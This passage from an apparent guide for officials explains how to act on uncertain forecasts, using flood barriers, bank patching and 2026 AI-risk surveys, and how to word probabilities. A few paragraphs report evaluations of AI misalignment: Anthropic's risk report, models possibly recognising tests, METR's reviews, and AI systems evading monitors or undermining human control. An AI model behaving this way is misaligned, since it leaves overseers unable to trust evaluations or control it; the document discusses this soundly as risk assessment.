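This advantage depends on the barriers still being available on Thursday. If there is more than about a 27% chance that another town takes them first, the officer does better to commit on Monday. Dale and Wicks also expect that when a forecast crosses the threshold for closing a barrier two days ahead, staff may start with something cheap, such as extra monitoring, and leave the closure until the day before.

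### When the experts disagree

Suppose instead that the experts' estimates of the chance of flooding run from 3% to 20%, on both sides of the 10% threshold. Sending the barriers wastes £14,000 on average if the true figure is 3% and saves £20,000 on average if it is 20%, so the rule does not settle whether to send them. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) formally describes the same problem, in which both forecaster and decision maker face indecision when the forecast is a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

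Averaging the estimates can hide the decision in the choice of formula. The ordinary average of 3% and 20% is 11.5%, which favours sending the barriers. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 7.7%, which favours keeping them in the depot. Both methods are respectable, and the official may never hear which one the adviser used. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares such formulas by the avoidable expense that each causes at a given threshold. It measures that expense against the choices of a decision maker who knows the true probability, which nobody knows for a one-off forecast about AI.

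A smaller action is often better. For £1,000, the officer could have staff ring the shops along the river and help them lift stock off the floor. If this avoids a tenth of the loss, or £40,000, the threshold for acting is 2.5%, which is below even the lowest estimate. The expected saving exceeds the cost by only £200 at 3% and by £7,000 at 20%, so the officer can act without waiting for the experts to agree.

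A low price alone doesn't make a step worth taking. A £1,000 step that avoided only a hundredth of the loss would have a threshold of 25%, above the barriers' 10%. Taking a small step can also weaken the case for a larger one. If the barriers would have protected the same stock, they now add only £160,000 of protection, so their threshold rises to 12.5%. At each stage, the officer should compare the extra cost with the extra damage avoided.

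Dale and Wicks work out stages like these for the Colne Barrier, which protects Colchester from tidal floods. If one run in 24 (4%) exceeds the level at which flooding starts, they suggest that staff talk to the Flood Forecasting Centre about why that run is so high, warn the press office and ask informally who could work. At three runs (12.5%), staff would formally check who is available for the rota. On 2 November 2010, six and a half days before a possible surge, eight runs exceeded the level, which would have justified both stages long before anyone had to close the barrier.

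Dale and Wicks also allow a safety margin when forecasts are unreliable, for instance by cutting a 20% threshold to 10%, though they warn that this may cause more false alarms.

### How policymakers react to unknown probabilities

Some officials may dislike a disputed probability for its own sake, regardless of the calculated result. Berger and Bosetti tested this in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* by interviewing 80 participants from 49 countries, for about 15 minutes each, at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Of the participants, 43 were climate negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups and universities.

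Each participant chose an urn, bet on drawing a red or a black ball from it, and could win €50 for the right colour. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. Another held 100 balls in an unknown mix. Participants chose the colour themselves, so they had no obvious reason to think the unknown urn worse. Even so, 46 of the 80 (57.5%) preferred the known mix, 22 were indifferent and 12 preferred the unknown one. In a similar experiment with 189 university students, 70.4% preferred the known mix.

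Another urn was closer to the officer's problem. Two experts with excellent records had judged its contents, and one thought all the balls were red while the other thought all were black. Of the 80 people offered a choice between this urn and the 50–50 one, 41 chose the 50–50 one, 23 were indifferent and 16 chose the urn the experts disagreed about.

Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain these choices. Berger and Bosetti also offered an urn whose balls were all red or all black, depending on a coin toss, so the odds of drawing either color were exactly 50–50. Of the 41 participants who treated it that way, 24 still cared whether they knew the mix in the other urn.

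The experiment differs from a real warning decision in several ways. Participants could win money but not lose any, only one in 50 would play for real money, and nobody would blame them for a wrong colour. They could also choose the known urn, which an official usually can't. In the flood example, an officer who does nothing faces an expected bill of between £12,000 and £80,000, depending on which expert is right. Sending the barriers narrows that range to between £26,000 and £60,000. A dislike of ambiguity is therefore a reason to act, and Berger and Bosetti cite research that reaches a similar conclusion about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In practice, an official may instead ask for another study, which can feel like reducing the ambiguity even if it won't settle anything in time.

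People also tend to accept ambiguity when a loss is likely and avoid it when a loss is unlikely, according to the research reviewed in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019). Warnings about AI mostly concern unlikely losses, so aversion is probably the more common reaction to them. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people decided how much to contribute without knowing what others would give. It concludes that policymakers should not worry too much about the ambiguity of problems such as climate change. However, the experiment used neutral wording that did not draw attention to the ambiguity, whereas experts who contradict each other in front of a minister make it much harder to miss.

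### Why a more accurate forecast may not lead to better decisions

An official given a disputed probability may well ask for a more accurate one, but whether that would help depends on the threshold. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) shows that an error in a probability does no harm as long as the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold. If a forecaster says 15% and the true chance is 30%, the officer sends the barriers either way. If the forecaster says 12% and the true chance is 8%, the officer spends £20,000 to avoid an average of £16,000 of damage, for an average loss of £4,000.

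Small errors like this are common even in good ensembles. *Estimation of ambiguity in ensemble forecasts* attributes them partly to the limited number of runs and partly to flaws in how the runs represent uncertainty. The limited number of runs is enough to matter on its own. If the true chance of a flood is 8%, a perfect 51-run ensemble will still show six or more floods, enough to send the barriers, more than one time in five. Mistakes near the threshold add little to the expected cost, because the two choices cost nearly the same there.

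The effect appears in flood warnings across Europe. Researchers re-ran EFAS forecasts for 2012 and 2013 in 768 river catchments, using all 15 possible combinations of four weather forecasts. They ranked the combinations by the accuracy of their river forecasts and by the value of their warnings, measured as the flood damage they would have avoided. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.01. However, the measure of value ignored the cost of false alarms, and the "observed" floods came from running measured rainfall through the same river model. The 15 combinations were also variants of one working system, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy is worthless. The combination of all four forecasts ranked high on both lists.

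Palmer and Richardson show that one of ECMWF's main accuracy scores equals the economic value of its forecasts, averaged over users with every possible cost-loss ratio and over every rainfall threshold. Because it is an average, the score can improve even if users who act at a 5% probability gain nothing. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather ensemble, points out that this kind of score puts much weight on thresholds that don't matter in practice, especially for extreme events, where preparing is often worthwhile at a small probability. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) concludes that a forecast needs good calibration in the range that matters for the decision.

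Palmer and Richardson's figures also show why officials with low thresholds should not ask for a single confident prediction. For rain over Europe in summer 2014, four and six days ahead, ECMWF's best single forecast had no value to users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios, who would have done better relying on how often it usually rains. The ensemble forecast was more valuable than the single forecast at every ratio.

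### A bank that could patch early

*Every pooling rule has its world* applies the same rule to deciding whether a person should review an AI system's answer before release. If the answer has a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. A company makes choices like this thousands of times, so it can check its probabilities. A bank that receives a warning about a new AI capability has much less evidence for judging how likely the harm is.

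Suppose a security agency tells a bank that a newly released AI model can write working attacks on a flaw in the bank's payment software. The bank's next routine date for installing patches is a month away. It could patch all its systems this weekend instead, at a cost of £300,000 in overtime, hurried testing and closed services. The rushed patch would also have a 1% chance of causing a £5m outage, which adds £50,000 to the expected cost. A successful attack would cost £20m. The patch would avoid 60% of that, because attackers might find another way in. These figures are illustrative.

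| Action this weekend | Cost | Loss avoided if an attack comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only the servers that face the internet | £40,000 | £6m | 0.7% |
| Patch everything | £350,000 | £12m | 2.9% |
| Patch the rest, having done the internet-facing servers | £310,000 more | £6m more | 5.2% |

If the experts' estimates for the coming month run from 1% to 10%, the bank should patch the internet-facing servers whichever expert is right. Whether to patch the rest is a harder decision, and the threshold for it is 5.2%, because the cheap step has already removed part of the risk.

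The probability in this calculation must be the chance that this bank suffers an attack in the month that early patching would cover. Published AI forecasts rarely come in that form. A 10% chance within four years, spread evenly, is only about 0.2% a month. A 30% chance that some large bank suffers an attack this month is roughly 0.6% for each of fifty equally exposed banks. Neither would justify patching even the internet-facing servers early. But if attackers move fastest in the weeks after a model's release, the first month's risk is far higher than average, and the forecaster is probably better placed than the bank to estimate how much higher.

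### Where the rule strains

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson presents the cost-loss model as useful for yes-or-no decisions but admits that it has obvious limitations. The most common problem is that nobody knows L, the size of the loss. Palmer and Richardson accept that a loss may include human suffering, but the model still requires a number for it. Dale and Wicks multiply the damage to homes by 2.6 to allow for other losses, a ratio taken from England's summer floods of 2007.

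They also have a method for losses that vary with the size of the flood. In one forecast for the Colne Barrier, nine of 24 runs exceeded the flood level, and the damage in those nine ranged from £26,000 to £514,000. The average over all 24 was £101,000, while closing the barrier cost £4,000. To use this method, staff need to know how damage rises with the water level, and nobody has comparable information for most AI harms.

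When L is a guess, it may help to calculate how large it would have to be to justify acting. If the chance of an attack is 1%, patching everything is worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than about £58m. A board that can't estimate the loss may still be able to say whether it could plausibly be that high. The same method works for e, which is often just as uncertain.

Irreversible losses are a deeper problem for the rule, because it minimises average cost over many occasions. The agency in the flood example comes out £1.0m ahead over 100 forecasts and can afford the bad ones. A bank with £15m of spare capital would not survive a £20m attack, so it cannot rely on the average. It should count the loss of the whole business as L and act at a lower probability, for much the same reason that people insure their houses. Some actions are also harder to undo than others. A developer that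 delays releasing a model for a month can still release it later, but once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it cannot get them back.

For the largest catastrophes, this calculation is almost useless as a guide. If a £1bn safeguard would avoid a tenth of a £1 trillion loss, the threshold is 1%. If someone argues that the loss would be £100 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and no panel of experts can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance. People are then mainly arguing about the size of the loss, and it is more honest to do that openly than through the probability.

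The rule also adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. Suppose the local council has to pay the £20,000 for the barriers, but only £50,000 of the £400,000 damage would fall on its budget. The barriers would save the council £25,000 of that, so its threshold is 80%, while the town's is 10%. The two thresholds would match if the council paid only £2,500 of the bill and somebody else, such as central government, paid the rest.

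AI developers are in a similar position. If a developer bears all the cost of delaying a model but only 5% of the harm the model might do, its threshold for delay is twenty times higher than society's. If a 2% chance of harm were enough to justify delay for society, the developer would wait for 40%. Before concluding that an official or a company has misunderstood a probability, a forecaster should find out whose losses they counted.

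## Judge how much an AI forecast can support

The bank deciding whether to patch early had estimates of the chance of an attack that ranged from 1% to 10%, and its calculation was only as good as those estimates. A duty officer has more reason to rely on a flood probability, because the flood service can show how accurate its earlier probabilities were. AI forecasters mostly can't do this yet, and some may never be able to for the events that worry officials most.

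### Checking percentages against what happened

To check calibration, a weather service groups past forecasts that gave about the same probability and counts how often the event followed in each group. If the 80 forecasts of 20% in the hypothetical flood record were perfectly calibrated, 16 floods would follow on average, but chance would put the count anywhere from about 9 to 23 in 19 out of 20 such records. Eighty forecasts are therefore enough to tell a true flood rate of 20% from one of 40%, but not from one of 25%.

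Weather services work around this by collecting many cases. They forecast for many places every day, and they can run today's model on the weather of past decades. Even so, fifty towns under one storm provide much less evidence than fifty separate cases, because they tend to flood together or not at all.

Very few AI forecasts have outcomes that are now known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, lists this among the field's main weaknesses.

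Low probabilities make the problem worse. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, that is hardly evidence against the forecaster, who gave that outcome a 95% chance. If 5% is right, the chance that the event doesn't happen in any of *n* independent cases is 0.95ⁿ, or about 90% for two cases. Statisticians usually reject a claim when the result had less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. That chance is 5.1% after 58 cases without the event and 4.8% after 59, so it takes 59 cases to reject the forecast. Dividing three by the forecast probability gives roughly the number of cases needed, which is about 300 for a 1% forecast. A yearly forecast about the whole world provides only one case a year, so 59 cases would take 59 years.

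A single event is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. If one forecaster says 5% a year, another says 0.1%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the first by 50 to 1. Each quiet year favours the second by only about 1.05 to 1, so it would take 78 quiet years to cancel out one event. Forecasters can therefore exaggerate a rare danger for a whole career without being found out, or they may understate it and look right until it happens.

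### What the experts forecast in mid-2026

The best recent evidence on expert opinion comes from a panel that answers new questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

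Experts gave a median 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. An official with a five-year budget needs a nearer date. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by then.

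The panel also considered a far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

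The institute describes the gap between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The gap for 2030 is more than twelvefold, although it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 0.08% from 0.2% by judgement. Anyone quoting the 10% figure should mention that it assumes rapid progress and covers the period to the end of the century.

These are medians, and the institute's summary doesn't show how far individual experts were from them. An earlier tournament by the same institute, in late 2022, gives some idea of the spread. AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The experts had months to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

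A forecast's exact definition matters as much as its number. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided this did not count because the models had already been released. A minister who had heard only "50% by 2030" could reasonably have thought the forecast event had just happened.

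### How definitions and wording move a date

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level depend heavily on the question asked. Sarma and colleagues compare two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording the same definition can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

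The answers also change quickly. One year earlier, researchers had given medians of 2060 and 2164, so the estimates came forward by 13 and 48 years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues think the direction is reliable because several methods agree on it, but that the exact dates are not.

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They advise officials to use forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do, rather than build a plan around one date. They also recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies, because an official can learn little from a 20% chance of an event about whether a particular action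 would reduce that chance.

### Whether to give a probability at all

Some researchers go further and argue that governments shouldn't use probabilities of extinction from AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of small impacts. AI extinction has neither, which leaves the third, the forecaster's own judgement, perhaps supported by a good record on other questions.

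Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record helps. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a second who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts under one common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher. They conclude that systematic overestimates of rare events are "empirically undetectable", which is too strong for rare events in general. Under another common rule, about a thousand questions would probably be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, all about events less than 1% likely. But nobody can assemble a thousand questions like human extinction, so their conclusion holds for extinction.

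Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These biases are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure them. Their political argument is stronger. A government that restricts what people may do because of a probability has to explain that probability to them, and it can't do so if the forecaster has no explanation either.

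Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible" and hold that restricting AI development would increase the danger. Both are claims about the future, and she asks "by how much?" Readers also interpret words like "negligible" quite differently, which is a problem for anyone writing a warning.

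Numbers also make it possible to catch people contradicting themselves. In Hickman's illustration, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Together, the last two estimates imply at least a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the sceptic's original figure. Hickman does not point out this contradiction, but nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

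She also cites Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is one success that she picked afterwards, but it shows that forecasters can be useful on unusual events when the question is clear and the deadline is near.

Hickman is right that officials can't avoid making a judgement. An official who turns down a £1bn safeguard that would avoid £100bn of damage has either judged the risk to be below 1% or decided on other grounds, and should be able to say which. But not every forecast is reliable enough to compare with a threshold for action. If forecasters can't distinguish 0.1% from 10%, their numbers are useful for little beyond finding out where they disagree and why.

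### The "10%" statements of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's forecast covers the ten years to 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is 2030, and the headline conflated the two periods.

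Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed similar figures from others, but they are not estimates of the same thing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The article gave no date for Hinton's estimate, and Amodei's wording could include outcomes less severe than extinction.

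The 10% in the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast is the share of the population killed. Its median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, even with rapid AI progress. Hubinger gave at least a 10% chance of everybody dying, in less than half the time. An official who sees "10%" in both forecasts might think they agree.

On the other side, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%. His company sells the chips that AI runs on. The Chinese newspaper report *AI "doomsday theory" refuted by UN experts* (Chen, 2026) quotes the figure. Nobody can support 0% either, just as forecasters can't justify a 0% chance of a flood when none of the 51 runs in a weather ensemble shows one.

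The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in a preliminary report in July that safeguards could not keep up with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The panel made no formal reply to Coxon, but several members spoke at an event in New York on 21 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, complained that people treat the risk as either the end of everything or nothing much.

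Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, drew the most useful distinction for an official, between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. Hubinger's post contains both kinds of statement. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI more capable than people does what its developers intend. He is in a good position to know that. He also called the risk from current models low. His "more than 10%" is an extrapolation. A minister could ask every developer for its alignment plan without taking a view on the percentage.

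### Asking for the evidence on each side

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests a way for officials to identify this difference. He argues that a single probability mixes randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks ignorance accounts for much more of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes.

In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable estimates of how likely the next roll is to show a star.

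- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. You know of one star among six sides, so it is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after you take away the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6, or about 67%.
- Probability, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, is 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6 because you haven't seen three of the six sides. If you saw them, belief, plausibility and probability would all be equal.

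Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of experts concerned about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. The 25% could mean that an expert has all the relevant evidence and a quarter of it points to extinction, in which case plausibility is also 25%. Or the expert could have almost no evidence, with 0.1% pointing to extinction, 0.3% pointing against it and 99.6% unknown. The probability is still 25%, because the known evidence splits one to three, but plausibility is 99.7%. In the first case, an official can compare 25% with an action threshold. In the second, it makes more sense to pay for research and avoid steps that can't be undone.

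He recommends that officials keep asking for the probability and add two questions:

1. How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
2. How strong is the evidence that it will not?

The arithmetic is less convincing than the questions. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, and the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If both experts instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, one standard formula gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be guessing, and that they have less practice with these measures than with probabilities. Plausibility is also a poor way to rank risks, because it is high for anything that nobody has studied.

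### Stating a conclusion together with its weakness

Evaluators often have to report before the evidence is good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a helpful example in its October 2026 review of an Anthropic report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic grades its claims in words, and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can together provide strong support, but only if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of the four claims at once.

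Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. An official who is told only that the risk is low misses the reason, which matters more because capabilities won't stay limited and the review gives no reassurance about stronger models.

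The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgments are in one sentence, so someone quoting it would have to cut it deliberately to leave out the warning.

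METR gave no percentage for these risks, which seems right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over a few months.

The security agency could use the same form to give the bank its conclusion, the reason for it and what could overturn it: "We think an attack on your payment software this month is unlikely, because we have seen no group use the flaw. We can see only some of the groups that might use it, and our assessment could change within days if somebody publishes a working attack."

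### Sorting forecasts into numbers, ranges and descriptions

A forecaster can put an AI forecast through the following questions before sending it.

1. Would two people who disagree about AI agree afterwards on whether the event had happened? If not, the forecaster should fix the event, the place and the date first. If that can't be done, a description is all that is left.
2. Has the same method already produced enough forecasts of this kind to check? For a probability *p*, the minimum is about 3/*p* independent cases, so 60 for a 5% forecast. If the method has passed such a check, it can carry a number.
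3. If it hasn't, do estimates from different people and methods, with the question worded in more than one way, fall within a usable range? No study says how wide is too wide. A reasonable limit is that the top should be no more than ten times the bottom, as with the bank's 1% to 10%, since an official can often find a step that is worth taking across a range like that.
4. If the range is wider still, the forecaster should leave it out of the main message and describe the evidence for the event, the evidence against it and what nobody knows. Anyone who asks for the estimates can still have them.

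| Forecast | What supports it | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempts on a large bank next month | Long monthly records | A number |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028 | Annual totals, which doubled from 2022 to 2025 | A range, wider than the $35bn to $50bn between the expert panel's two scenarios |
| Arrival of human-level AI | Surveys, markets and trends in computing power | A range of dates for each definition |
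| Extinction from AI by 2036 | No past cases, and estimates for 2100 that differ 250-fold between groups | A description |

Forecasters can sometimes justify a range for a trend when they can't for an event. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported the UN panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. If that continues for a year, complexity will grow about three- to eightfold, and anyone can then check the forecast.

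Forecasters can also move a subject up the list by asking smaller questions with nearer deadlines, such as whether a named type of attack will hit a hospital this year, or whether a developer will report that a model tried to evade its monitors. If a forecaster answers 60 separate questions at around 5% and none of the events happens, there is already reason to think the figures were too high, and if ten happen, there is much better reason to think they were too low.

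## Choose between words, numbers, ranges and scenarios

Two messages containing the same forecast can leave officials with very different impressions. The Environment Agency faced this problem when it considered putting probabilities in its flood warnings. In *Communication and dissemination of probabilistic flood warnings*, a study for the agency, Kashefi, Lumbroso and colleagues (2009) showed five mock-up warnings to four groups of eight residents in Fleetwood, Oxford, Kinmel Bay and Purley. Of the 32 residents, 29 had been through a flood. The researchers then showed the same mock-ups to emergency responders, such as councils and utility companies, at two workshops.

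### Words

*Probabilistic flood warnings* (Lumbroso, Twigger-Ross and colleagues, 2009) prints two mock-up forecasts side by side, one giving the chance of severe flooding on each of the next five days in words and the other in percentages. "Is very likely more than probable or is probable more than very likely?" asked a man in Fleetwood about the worded version. The percentages were 9%, 30%, 55%, 85% and 47%. "Probable" covers both the 55% and the 47%, although at 47% a flood is slightly more likely not to happen. Many residents preferred the percentages, which they thought left less room for interpretation. They also found 30% more alarming than "unlikely".

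Readers have similar trouble with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested its terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. The vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to a summary by Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the numbers to the sentence doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

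Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with eight sentences from US intelligence reports and 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind. The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant read "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

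The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets after the word. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, made no clear difference. In an earlier climate study that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers opened the table only about one time in eight. A glossary at the back of an AI risk report will probably help as little.

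The official ranges differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO. US intelligence agencies use it for 55–80%, so a 58% chance is "likely" on their scale but not on NATO's.

Words for probabilities also imply advice. In the experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. This matters most for the low probabilities typical of early flood warnings and AI warnings. On the US intelligence scale, Monday's 20% chance of a flood is on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Either phrase sounds like a reason to leave the barriers in the depot, even though sending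 them was worthwhile at any probability above 10%.

Some people choose words over numbers because words are vague. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, asked academic researchers to tell government policymakers how large an effect an economics paper had found, using either a number or a phrase such as "the effect was substantial". Researchers who earned more when the policymaker guessed correctly chose words 13% of the time. Those who earned more when the guess moved in one direction did so 29 percentage points more often, and policymakers paired with them guessed effects 22% larger. In a companion experiment with US adults, knowing about the sender's incentive did little to protect recipients.

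An AI developer that wants to release a model has this kind of incentive, and so does a campaigner who wants to stop the release. Even a neutral expert may prefer to stay vague. Philip Tetlock, who ran the tournaments that identified superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He added that eminent forecasters have little to gain from giving a number and could lose status if it is wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

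Words are still the right format for explaining reasons and for describing dangers where nobody can justify a probability. When there is a figure, it should go in the same sentence as the probability term, such as "unlikely". For a low-probability warning, it may be better to give only the figure, because an official who reads "very unlikely (8%)" still sees the reassuring words first.

### Numbers

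Deciding whether to salt a town's roads resembles the barrier decision on a smaller scale, because salt costs much less than a night of untreated ice. Participants in an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, made this choice repeatedly, using a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computer. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports the same pattern across her group's work. A stated chance, such as 30%, helps people tell when a precaution is needed and makes them trust the forecast more, and people without higher education benefit too.

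Experiments like these usually recruit students or members of the public, who make the same kind of choice many times and find out each time whether they were right. An official may face a decision about AI only once and never learn what would have happened otherwise. Participants also don't face an inquiry if they make a mistake. The finding that ordinary people can use a percentage probably carries over to officials, who have at least as much practice with figures, but it is less clear that officials would act on one as freely.

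In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested 407 officials from two advanced military courses, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some read, for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while others read that there was a 65% chance. Participants then rated, on scales from one to seven, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information.

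The experiment did not support opponents of numbers, who had long argued that percentages make a guess look scientific and so encourage officials to act on it. Among 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue, support for going ahead was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the other 208, who judged three operations each, numbers lowered support by an average of 0.10, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, support fell by 0.45. Numbers may therefore make officials more cautious, but the evidence from officials comes mostly from one hostage scenario.

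The extra willingness to wait may not always help somebody sending a warning. In these stories, going ahead was the risky choice and waiting was the careful one. With floods and cyberattacks, waiting is usually riskier, and an official who responds to "20%" by asking for another forecast may use up the 48 hours that the barriers need. The experiment did not test a warning, so this is only a possibility, but it is reason enough to put the last date for acting next to the number.

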